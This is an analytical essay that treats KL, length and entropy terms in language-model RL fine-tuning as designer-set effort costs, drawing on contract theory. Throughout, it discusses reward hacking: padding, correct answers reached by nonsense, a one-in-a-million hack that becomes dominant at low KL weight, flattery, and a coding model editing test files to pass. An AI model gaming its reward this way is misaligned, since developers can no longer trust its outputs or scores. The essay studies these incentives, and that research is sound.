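# KL penalties, length penalties and entropy bonuses as incentive costs set by the designer

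## Wages, rewards and the missing cost of effort

KL penalties, length penalties and entropy bonuses are terms that developers add to the training objective when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn higher scores. A KL penalty lowers the score as the model drifts from a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from. A length penalty lowers it for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. An entropy bonus raises it when the model keeps its choices random. Developers mostly add these terms for practical reasons, such as keeping training stable or holding down computing costs. In form, though, the terms resemble the cost a worker bears in doing a job, which economists have modelled since the 1970s.

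Contract theory, the economics of paying people whose work the payer cannot fully observe, depends on effort being costly to the worker. If salespeople did not mind hard work, an employer could pay a flat wage, ask for hard work and get it. A language model in training has no effort cost until its designer writes one into the objective. The added penalties and bonuses therefore allow an unusual check on the theory, because researchers can give an artificial effort cost to a learner that had none and see which of the theory's results return.

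Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, likened a misspecified reward function to an incomplete contract, one that fails to cover everything the parties care about. Their comparison concerns what the principal rewards, but workers and models differ most in the costs the agent bears.

### A salesperson on commission

Economists call the party who pays the "principal" and the party who acts the "agent". *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small numerical example of this relationship. The version below uses the same numbers but adds a salesperson.

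| What the salesperson does | No sale (worth 0) | Small sale (worth 1) | Large sale (worth 7) | Expected sales | Effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | certain | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard work | – | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2 |

The employer can see the sale but not the work, so pay can depend only on the sale. A small sale makes it more likely that the salesperson put in only ordinary effort, but doesn't prove it, because hard work sometimes ends in a small sale too. The salesperson alone bears the effort cost, which is the disutility of working expressed in money. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) notes that a rational agent picks the cheapest action unless pay is tied to results, and here the cheapest action is to do nothing.

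Suppose the employer offers a commission, a fixed share *s* of the sale's value. Ordinary work gives the salesperson 4*s* − 1 on average, and hard work gives 6*s* − 2. By convention, the salesperson breaks ties in the employer's favour, so they do ordinary work once the commission reaches 1/4 and hard work once it reaches 1/2. The participation constraint also requires the job to leave the salesperson at least as well off as walking away, which is worth zero here. Under limited liability, pay can never be negative, so the employer cannot collect money from the salesperson after a bad month.

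At a commission of 1/4, the salesperson does ordinary work, the employer keeps 3 of the 4 in expected sales, and the remaining 1 exactly covers the cost of the effort. At 1/2, the salesperson works hard and expected sales rise to 6. The employer again keeps 3, and the salesperson receives 3 for effort that cost 2. The extra 1 is rent, the amount an agent receives beyond the minimum needed for it to take part. The lower commission avoids the rent but creates distortion, a gap between what the agent does and what would be best for both sides together. Ordinary work produces a joint surplus of 3, while hard work would produce 4.

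Raising the cost of hard work from 2 to 2.1 breaks that tie. The employer now needs a 55% commission to induce hard work, and keeps only 2.7. An employer restricted to plain commissions will therefore settle for ordinary work at a 25% commission, even though hard work would produce the larger joint surplus (3.9 against 3). This is a minimal example of the trade-off between rent and distortion. Better contracts can soften it. With the original costs, Dütting and colleagues find that the best contract pays a bonus of 3 on a large sale and nothing otherwise, which raises the employer's take to 3.5 but still leaves the salesperson a rent of 1/2.

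The employer's poor view of the work can't fully explain the rent. Suppose the salesperson pays the employer 4 in advance and keeps every sale. Hard work then yields 6 − 2 − 4 = 0, no worse than refusing, so the salesperson accepts and works hard. The employer collects the entire joint surplus while seeing no more than before. Limited liability rules this out, because after a small sale the salesperson would be 3 out of pocket. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, first wrote that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring give agents some rents, and weakened this to "could" after a commenter pointed to a model with both features and no rent. The example supports the commenter, because hidden work creates a rent only when combined with something like a floor on pay.

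The economic theory of weak incentives uses a different version of the model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) drop limited liability and assume that the agent dislikes risk. The agent divides effort among several tasks at a private cost, the principal observes noisy signals of the results, and the wage is a fixed salary plus an amount proportional to each signal. The agent's payoff is the expected wage minus the private cost of effort and a premium for bearing income risk. Changing the salary moves money between the parties without changing what the agent does, so the principal can lower it until the agent earns no rent.

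The designer still has to choose the strength of the incentive, meaning how much the agent's payoff rises per unit of measured performance, relative to the cost of acting. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for weak incentives, which economists call low-powered, where part of the job is not measured. For example, when a school pays teachers by test scores, they teach less curiosity and writing.

### How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning works

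Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already produce fluent text. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the policy samples a response token by token, a scorer assigns the response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In the basic setup, each episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

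Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, updates the policy by comparing its responses with one another. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) sets out this rule along with the plain objective. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times, gets it right once, and receives +1 for the right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the normalized scores are about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update makes every token in the right answer more probable in proportion to +1.73, including tokens that contributed nothing.

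Scores come mainly from learned reward models and verifiable rewards. A learned reward model is a second network that developers train to predict human preferences. OpenAI trained the one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. A verifiable reward comes from an objective check, which *Sparsity Curse* (2026) says can be an answer checker, a rule-based evaluator or a set of executable tests. The reward can be as simple as the one in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which is +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, with nothing for style or length.

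Either kind of score is a proxy reward, a number that training maximizes and that only approximates the true objective. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. For example, padding raises the score from a reward model that favours long text, and a correct answer that follows from nonsense passes a checker that examines only the final line.

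### What the bare objective leaves out

Without added terms, the objective is just the expected score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response, *π* the policy and *r* the proxy reward. The salesperson's payoff was pay minus cost, but this expression includes only the pay. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns a standard reinforcement-learning problem into a principal–agent problem by adding a cost function over the agent's actions and defining the agent's utility as payment minus that cost.

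A correct proof of 200 tokens and a correct proof of 20,000 tokens earn the same +1. A response that switches language halfway through, or tries forty dead ends that would exhaust a person, loses no reward unless the scorer penalizes it. Delay doesn't reduce the reward either. Reinforcement learning traditionally shrinks later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which works a little like impatience, but Lambert notes that implementations for language models usually set the factor to 1.

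Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the point formally for right-or-wrong rewards. Every policy that gives only correct responses attains the maximum, and the objective is "completely flat" across all of them. In Dymetman's toy case there are five possible responses, three of them correct, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One policy could keep those proportions and answer with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Another could give the first correct response every single time. Both score 1, and nothing in the objective favours either. (A KL penalty breaks the tie, in favour of the policy that keeps the proportions.)

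Two differences between the model and the salesperson follow directly from the formulas. The first is that the salesperson stops working if the commission falls to zero, since idleness takes less effort, while the model has no tendency to shirk when every response earns the same reward. In that case all policies are equally good and the expected update is zero, so the model stays where it was. Its objective has no effort term that would favor one action over another.

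The other difference is that, without a cost term, making the incentive stronger doesn't change the best policy. Doubling the commission from 1/4 to 1/2 moved the salesperson from ordinary work to hard work. Doubling every reward in the bare objective leaves the best policy unchanged, because whatever maximizes *r* also maximizes 2*r*. With GRPO, even the individual updates stay the same, because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which also doubles.

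"Incentive" is a slightly awkward word here. *Alignment as equilibrium design*, an essay that applies the economics of law enforcement to AI training, uses it to mean the selection pressure that training applies to policies, which does not require a model to weigh rewards consciously. Similarly, "a policy trades reward against a penalty" is shorthand for how the optimizer shifts probability among responses. Researchers disagree about whether trained models come to pursue reward as a goal of their own, but the comparison with contracts does not depend on the answer.

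### Limits that are not charges

Real training runs also limit a policy in other ways, some of which resemble effort costs. For example, developers cap the number of tokens in a response. A response that hits the cap before reaching an answer will usually fail its check, so very long responses can lose reward. Below the cap, however, an extra token carries no penalty, whereas a worker can tire well before the working day ends.

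Small update steps and clipping limit how fast a policy changes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, compares the probability of each sampled token under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio passes a set margin in the direction the reward favours, PPO stops pushing it further. Lambert describes one to four update steps per batch as common, after which the comparison restarts from the new policy. With a margin of 20%, a token's probability could rise by a fifth in each batch and be about six times its original value after ten, with nothing pulling it back. A policy that trains only briefly will stay near its starting point, which can look like the effect of a penalty, but further training moves it away. A penalty in the objective still affects which policy is optimal, however long training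 lasts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom draw a similar distinction for firms, where an employer can reward the task it wants done or restrict the activities that compete with it. They expect employers to use restrictions when performance is hard to measure. A token cap and a clipping margin are restrictions.

A model of AI training can also borrow from contract theory without including an effort cost. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model by giving the AI agent a fixed budget of resources to divide among dimensions of quality, some of which the evaluation misses. They prove that the agent puts too little into the missed dimensions. The budget creates an opportunity cost, because more polish means less fact-checking. But it gives the agent no reason to do less in total, and doubling the agent's weight on every dimension does not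 change its allocation, just as with the bare objective. The result also requires the dimensions to compete for the same resources, which is plausible for a model working close to its token limit but much less so for one that could check its facts by writing more. Their framework can explain why effort goes to the wrong places, but determining how hard to push on reward as a whole requires a cost to weigh against the reward.

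### The objective with the charges written in

Designers can supply such a cost. With all three terms added, the objective becomes

$$\text{reward} \;-\; \beta\cdot\text{KL} \;-\; \lambda\cdot\text{length} \;+\; \alpha\cdot\text{entropy}$$

where each quantity is an average over prompts and over the policy's responses.

- The designer charges β, the KL weight, for each nat (the unit of information when logarithms are natural) of KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.
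- The designer charges λ, the token price, for each token of the response.
- The designer pays α, the entropy weight, for each nat of entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses, and this amounts to a charge on certainty.

With a length penalty alone, at an invented value of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 500 tokens is worth 0.95 and one of 4,000 tokens is worth 0.6, where both used to be worth 1. Response length now matters as effort did for the salesperson.

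Any of the weights can be zero, and practice varies. *Sparsity Curse* describes the KL penalty as a common addition, while Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now switch it off. When the weights are not all zero, the size of the reward affects the best policy, and doubling *r* has the same effect as halving β, λ and α together. The designer, who knows the reward and the weights exactly, can therefore set incentive strength by changing either. (GRPO is a partial exception. It normalizes the rewards and usually applies the KL penalty separately, so doubling the rewards still does nothing, and the designer has to change β.) An employer can choose only the commission and must take the salesperson's dislike of work as given, often without knowing how large it is.

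Two questions remain to be answered by derivation and experiment. The first is whether a designer should raise the penalties and the entropy bonus relative to the reward when the proxy reward measures the true objective badly, as an employer should weaken a commission that rests on a poor measure. The second is whether the trade-off between rent and distortion also appears in training. The employer accepted ordinary work because hard work would have cost too much in commission. But reward is just a number, so a designer can give out any amount without becoming poorer, and a policy cannot turn down the job.

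## The KL penalty as a charge for departing from the reference model

A KL penalty charges the policy for giving responses different probabilities from those the reference model gives them. With π₀ for the reference model, the divergence on a prompt *x* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm compares how likely a response is under the policy and under the reference model, and the sum averages these logarithms over the policy's responses. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, so researchers call the version above the reverse KL and distinguish it from the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses.

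In Dymetman's toy case, the reference model is right half the time. A policy that is always right and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses doubles the probability of each one, giving a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first correct response raises its probability from 0.10 to 1, giving a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.07 and 0.23, although both policies earn the same reward.

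More generally, if the reference model assigns probability *p*₀ to a response, a policy that always gives that response incurs a KL penalty of β·ln(1/*p*₀). The same formula gives the smallest penalty for always choosing from a set of responses, where *p*₀ is the set's total probability under the reference model. The policy reaches this minimum by keeping the reference model's proportions within the set.

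### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the designer's objective is the expected reward minus the charge:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

The best policy has a simple formula if β is positive and the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Take the reference probabilities, multiply each by exp(*r*/β), and divide by the total so that they sum to 1:

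$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

To see that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r* = β·ln(π\*/π₀) + β·ln *Z*. Substituting that into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy, and the most the objective can reach is β·ln *Z*, or β·log E_π₀[exp(*r*/β)]. (A real network can't represent every distribution, and training stops at some point, so an actual policy falls short of this value by β times its divergence from π\*.)

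The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds. For two responses *a* and *b*,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Each additional β of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7. When β is very large, the policy stays very close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only the highest-scoring responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. With a right-or-wrong reward, that limit is the reference model conditioned on being right. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accordingly treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way to draw conditional samples from a pre-trained model.

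### A rare hack

Suppose the reference model produces a particular hack once in a million responses. The hack earns 1 point more than the other responses, which all earn the same. A model that always produced the hack would have a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. The table applies the odds formula to this example.

| KL weight β | Charge for making the hack certain | How often the optimal policy hacks |
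|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 2.2% |
| 0.08 | 1.11 | 21% |
| 0.07 | 0.97 | 62% |
| 0.06 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 99.8% |

The optimal policy starts to hack most of the time roughly when β is low enough that the KL penalty for always hacking is less than the 1 point the hack earns. At β = 0.05, the policy gains 0.998 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.689, for a net gain of 0.309 over the reference model. At β = 0.1, it hacks in about one response in 46. No value of β eliminates the hack, because the first small increase in its probability adds almost no penalty.

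The KL penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference model, not how harmful it is. If the reference model answers in rhyming verse once in a million responses, a policy that always rhymes incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, the same as one that always hacks. If the reference model already flatters the user in 30% of its responses, a policy that always flatters incurs only 1.2 nats, or 0.06 points at β = 0.05. The penalty is therefore better suited to restraining strange behaviour than bad habits the reference model already has.

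The table describes the optimal policy, which training may never find. The policy has to sample the hack before the reward can reinforce it. If the policy kept producing the hack at the reference model's rate, a run of 320,000 sampled responses would have about a 27% chance of containing it at least once. So a short run can look safe at a KL weight where the optimal policy hacks almost every time.

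### What the training code actually charges

The number of possible responses is far too large for a program to compute the sum in the definition, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they sample. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into one term per token:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

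Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *y*<ₜ is everything before it. The per-token term, known as K1, is the simplest estimator of the KL divergence. When it is negative, the policy receives a credit. Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no", the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 for "yes". Then each "yes" incurs a charge of ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats, and each "no" earns a credit of 1.61 nats. The average charge over the policy's choices is 0.37 nats, which is the true divergence.

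A second estimator, K3, sets each token's penalty to ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the token's reference probability divided by its policy probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no", and the average is again 0.37. Developers often prefer K3 because it is never negative and is generally less noisy.

Both estimators give the correct charge on average, but training depends on the gradient, which is how the charge changes as the policy changes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gradient a program computes depends on where it puts the estimate. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, which makes responses with large charges less likely. Or it can put the estimate in the loss, the function it differentiates directly, but this ignores the fact that a changed policy also samples different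 tokens. The correct gradient is the sum of the effects of these two placements. For K1, the effect of the loss placement averages to zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient by itself.

For the yes/no example, the middle column below shows the rate at which the penalty rises with the probability of "yes". Where the rate is positive, the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference model. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

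| Estimator and placement | Push towards the reference model, in nats | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on the policy on average. Some of these runs became unstable, probably because the term still adds noise, while the stable ones performed about as well as training with no penalty. K3 in the reward is worse in this example, because it penalizes "no" more than "yes" and so pushes the policy further from the reference model. The direction of the push depends on the probabilities. For a token that the policy has raised from 1% to 10%, the push is in the right direction but too weak. Shah and colleagues found complete or partial collapse with K3 in the reward at every KL weight they tried, from 0.05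 to 1, and suggested that its high bias and variance were the cause.

GRPO popularized putting the K3 estimator in the loss. Training with it is stable, but on average its gradient is that of a forward KL at each token, rather than the reverse KL that K3 estimates. It also penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference model and ignores later departures that the token makes more likely.

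The difference between forward and reverse KL can be large. Shah and colleagues do not apply their result to reward hacking, but the rare hack above illustrates the difference in the simple case where the whole response is a single token. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so a one-in-a-million response barely affects it, and the policy is penalized mainly for abandoning the reference model's usual responses. Setting the derivative of reward minus penalty to zero gives an optimal hack rate of about 1 − β. That is 95% at β = 0.05, close to the earlier figure, but 90% at β = 0.1, where the reverse KL gave 2%. Real responses have many tokens, so these percentages don't carry over directly. Still, two developers who both report a KL weight of 0.1 may be imposing quite different penalties.

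The choice of estimator also affected accuracy. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss for both models. The relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training material. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was about 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Large training runs often use responses sampled from a slightly older version of the policy, and then none of the four configurations gives an exact gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilized such runs when they were unstable without a penalty.

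### The same cost in control theory and economics

Penalizing an agent for changing a probability distribution is an older idea than language-model fine-tuning. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) used it to simplify control problems, such as moving a limb or steering a vehicle. In an ordinary control problem, the agent chooses actions that determine the probabilities of the next states, but Todorov's agent chooses those probabilities directly. The objective penalizes the agent for the KL divergence of its choice from the "passive dynamics", which describe how the system would move if nobody controlled it, and for being in undesirable states.

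The solution has the same form as π\*. The agent multiplies each passive probability by the exponential of minus the future cost, then normalizes. Todorov's smallest example is a fair coin where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38, compared with 0.5 for leaving the coin fair and 0.69 for forcing tails every time. The connection with fine-tuning is now standard enough that *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) has a section on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) titled "RLHF as KL-Regularized Control".

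Todorov also shows when this charge resembles physical effort. If normally distributed noise moves the system, and the agent can shift the mean of the distribution but not change its shape, the KL divergence equals the square of the shift divided by twice the variance. This is a quadratic energy cost, and economists often assume a quadratic cost for effort too.

Some economists have modeled an agent's cost in a contract as a divergence. Hebert (2018), in *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, studied an agent who can both slack off and take excessive risks. Krähmer (2026), in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, describes that agent as choosing a whole distribution of returns, at a cost given by a divergence. Hebert's costs come from a family of divergences that includes KL, and Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2022), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, note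 that KL is the only member for which debt is exactly optimal.

The formula for π\* helps explain why debt does well. The agent keeps the return minus the payment to the investor, so it multiplies each baseline probability by the exponential of that amount divided by the cost weight. A payment that is the same for every return cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so it doesn't distort the agent's choice. Limited liability rules out a completely fixed payment, because the agent can't hand over more than the project earned. Debt comes closest, since the payment is fixed except when the return falls short of it. Hebert shows that the variance of the payment summarizes the welfare loss, and that debt has the lowest variance among limited-liability securities with the same expected value.

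Mattsson and Weibull (2023), in *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, also let the agent choose any distribution over outcomes and obtain a pure debt contract when the agent is risk neutral. They require that merging outcomes with equal pay leave the problem unchanged. The KL charge has this property at the optimum. A hack that the policy could phrase in a thousand ways, each with a reference probability of one in a billion, incurs no larger a KL charge than a single hack with a reference probability of one in a million.

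Georgiadis and colleagues give a general rule for the pay that makes an agent choose a particular distribution. At each outcome, the agent's utility from pay must equal the marginal cost of moving probability to that outcome, plus a constant. For a policy that gives every response some probability, inserting the KL charge gives

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}$$

which is the formula for π\* solved for the reward. To make a policy use the one-in-a-million hack half the time, for instance, the reward for it must be 13.8β above the reward for everything else. The designer's problem and the employer's problem thus share a first-order condition, at least when the employer faces a risk-neutral agent with KL costs.

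### Does the penalty restore effort cost?

The case for treating the KL penalty as an effort cost has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A worker's effort cost makes the worker weigh each action against the pay for it.
2. A KL penalty makes the policy weigh each departure from the reference model against the reward for it.
3. So a KL penalty gives the policy an effort cost.

The first premise is true of the standard model, but it leaves out part of what an effort cost does. In the version that Dütting and colleagues present, the zero-cost action represents opting out of the contract, and the salesperson's costs rise with expected sales. An effort cost therefore also determines which behaviour has zero cost, and it usually rises as expected results improve.

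The odds formula shows that the second premise is true of the reverse KL at the optimum. But the premise can fail in practice. If a developer puts K1 in the loss, the penalty creates no trade-off on average. How strong the incentive should be depends on how well the proxy reward tracks the true objective.

The conclusion is harder to accept, mainly because the action that avoids the penalty is different. A salesperson with no commission stays at home, but a policy with a KL penalty and no difference in reward between responses returns to behaving like the reference model, which may mean writing long and careful answers. The policy is then penalized for being lazy. If the reference model refuses a request once in a thousand times, always refusing gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, even though a refusal takes hardly any work.

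The same point applies to the quality of results. Suppose ordinary work, with an even chance of a small or large sale, cost the salesperson nothing, and any other behaviour cost its KL divergence from ordinary work. Raising the chance of a large sale to 5/6 would then cost 0.24 nats, the same as lowering it to 1/6, so the salesperson would need compensation for selling badly. KL costs do not rise as output improves, which Georgiadis and colleagues call an "unappealing feature". They assume in their own model that costs do rise with output. Krähmer makes the same assumption and therefore excludes divergences.

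This problem comes more from the baseline than from the formula. In Todorov's problems, the baseline is what happens when the agent does nothing, such as an arm hanging under gravity, so the KL charge is a reasonable measure of exertion. In fine-tuning, the baseline is a reference model that already has learned patterns of behavior. The closest workplace equivalent is probably the cost of changing how an employee does the job, which can be large even when the new way is easier.

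Abrupt changes in behaviour are a weaker objection. Cutting β from 0.086 to 0.062 raises the hack's share of responses from 10% to 90%, but the salesperson's behaviour jumped too, at commissions of 1/4 and 1/2. And a KL charge does not always produce jumps. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution and the reward is a fixed multiple *s* of the score, then scores under π\* are also normal, with the same variance and a mean that is higher by *s*/β times that variance. Doubling the incentive *s* therefore doubles the improvement, as it would with a quadratic effort cost.

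The hack produces a jump because it is rare and has a much higher reward than everything near it. A designer who tunes β by checking a few hundred outputs would usually miss the hack at β = 0.2, where it appears in about one response in 6,700, but at 0.05 almost every response is the hack. Doubling the reward gap has the same effect as halving β. If the hack earned 2 extra points instead of 1, a KL weight of 0.1 would allow as much hacking as 0.05 does in the table.

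A more serious difference is when the penalty applies. A salesperson finds the work tiring every day, and might slack off if the commission ended. The KL penalty exists only in the training objective. After deployment, no program computes the model's divergence or reward, and its weights stay fixed. The trade-off between reward and penalty shaped the model's behaviour during training, so it keeps departing from the reference model even though neither now applies.

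Even during training, the KL penalty covers only the prompts in the training set. If the policy learns a habit on those prompts that also changes its answers to other kinds of question, the penalty doesn't count those other changes. The penalty also restrains the policy only while the designer keeps it in the objective. If a developer trains the same model further with β set to zero, training can reinforce the one-in-a-million hack as soon as it appears in a sample and scores higher than the alternatives.

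## When weak incentives are best

A designer can use the formula for the optimal policy to work out what training will produce at each value of β, but not to decide which value to choose. Similarly, an employer who knows exactly how a salesperson will respond to every commission rate still has to choose a rate.

The traditional economic argument for a low commission is that strong incentives make a worker's income depend on luck, and most workers want extra pay to accept that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this explained too little, because employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond readily to bonuses. They looked instead at the parts of a job that such measures leave out.

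### A builder on a fixed wage

Home remodelling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and disruptive and commercial construction contracts often include such a reward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the builder divides time between an activity the homeowner can measure (finishing quickly) and one the homeowner can't (attention to detail, courtesy, useful advice). A job done without care is worthless, however quickly it is finished. The builder's cost of effort depends only on the total time worked, and the builder is content to work up to some limit without a bonus.

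Suppose the builder can work at most eight hours a day, and a day's work is worth the square root of the product of the hours spent on care and the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and follows the homeowner's wishes. Four hours on each makes the day's work worth 4. If the homeowner adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the builder spends all eight hours on speed, because care is just as tiring and earns nothing extra. The day's work is then worth 0. A fine for speed is no better, because the builder then spends no time on speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk and the homeowner measures speed perfectly.

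The result is this stark because the two activities are perfect substitutes in the builder's costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out a milder case, a teacher who covers basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. The best bonus rate on test scores is

$$b=\frac{B_1-d\,B_2}{1+\text{risk term}}$$

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of a little more teaching of each kind, and *d* is the amount of higher-order teaching that the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic skills. The risk term grows with the noise in the tests and with the teacher's dislike of risk, and it is zero if either is absent.

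Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 1 at the margin and there is no risk term. If the teacher drops 0.8 units of higher-order teaching for each unit of basic skills, the best bonus rate is 0.2. If the teacher drops one full unit, the best rate is zero, and if more than one, it is negative, although paying for low scores would presumably lower scores without changing the teaching. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, *d* is negative and the school should reward test scores by more than basic skills are worth on their own. So a poorly measured task weakens the best incentive on a well-measured one only to the extent that doing more of one means doing less of the other.

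Fast-food chains fit this account fairly well. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after paying royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Unlike a salaried manager, a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, and so has a reason to protect it despite the strong incentive to increase current sales. Some of these cases could have other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede, for instance, that homeowners change their plans so often that a completion deadline might not hold anyway.

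### Doing without risk aversion

A policy that maximizes expected reward is indifferent to risk, so the argument would have little relevance to language models if it required a risk-averse agent. Random scoring errors that don't depend on the response average out, so they slow training but don't change which policy is best.

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes the standard one-task model, in which noise in the performance measure matters only if the worker is risk-averse. For a risk-neutral worker, the best bonus rate is 1 however noisy the measure is, so the worker keeps the full value of any extra output.

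Holmstrom and Milgrom write that risk aversion "is not essential" to their analysis. They suggest assuming instead that the worker can manipulate the performance measure, at some waste of resources. With a suitable cost of manipulation, the best incentives are exactly the same as in the version with noise and risk. Manipulating a measure is also much closer to reward hacking than income risk is.

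Holmstrom and Milgrom also model the restrictions that can stand in for strong incentives. In their model, an employer can forbid each kind of private business during working hours but can't limit how much of it an employee does. The higher the commission, the more kinds of private business the employer should allow, because the commission already draws the employee's time towards the job. This is why a salesperson on commission can run errands at noon while a salaried bureaucrat can't. In the slides for a Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) similarly describes employment as combining weak incentives with many constraints, and contracting as combining strong incentives with few constraints.

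A KL penalty is partly interchangeable with a limit on KL divergence. The policy that maximizes reward minus β·KL also earns the highest reward of any policy that diverges no further from the reference model. Raising β and tightening a cap on divergence therefore select from the same family of policies. Banning particular activities remains a separate tool. For example, a developer can make test files read-only so that a coding model can't pass by editing them.

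### Alignment between the measure and the objective

Two papers by the economist George Baker examine how weak an incentive should be: *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). The simplest version of the answer uses a model that Gibbons and Kaplan credit to Feltham and Xie (1994) in *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (2015).

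A risk-neutral worker chooses two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The employer values them at *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, but the performance measure records *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂, and the employer pays a bonus of *b* per unit of the measure. The worker's effort cost is ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²). The worker raises each action until its marginal cost equals its marginal pay, which gives *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂. The joint surplus, value minus effort cost, is then

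$$b\,(f\cdot g)-\tfrac12\,b^2|g|^2$$

Here *f*·*g* is short for *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂, and |*g*| is the length of *g* as an arrow on a graph. The surplus is highest at

$$b^*=\frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}=\frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

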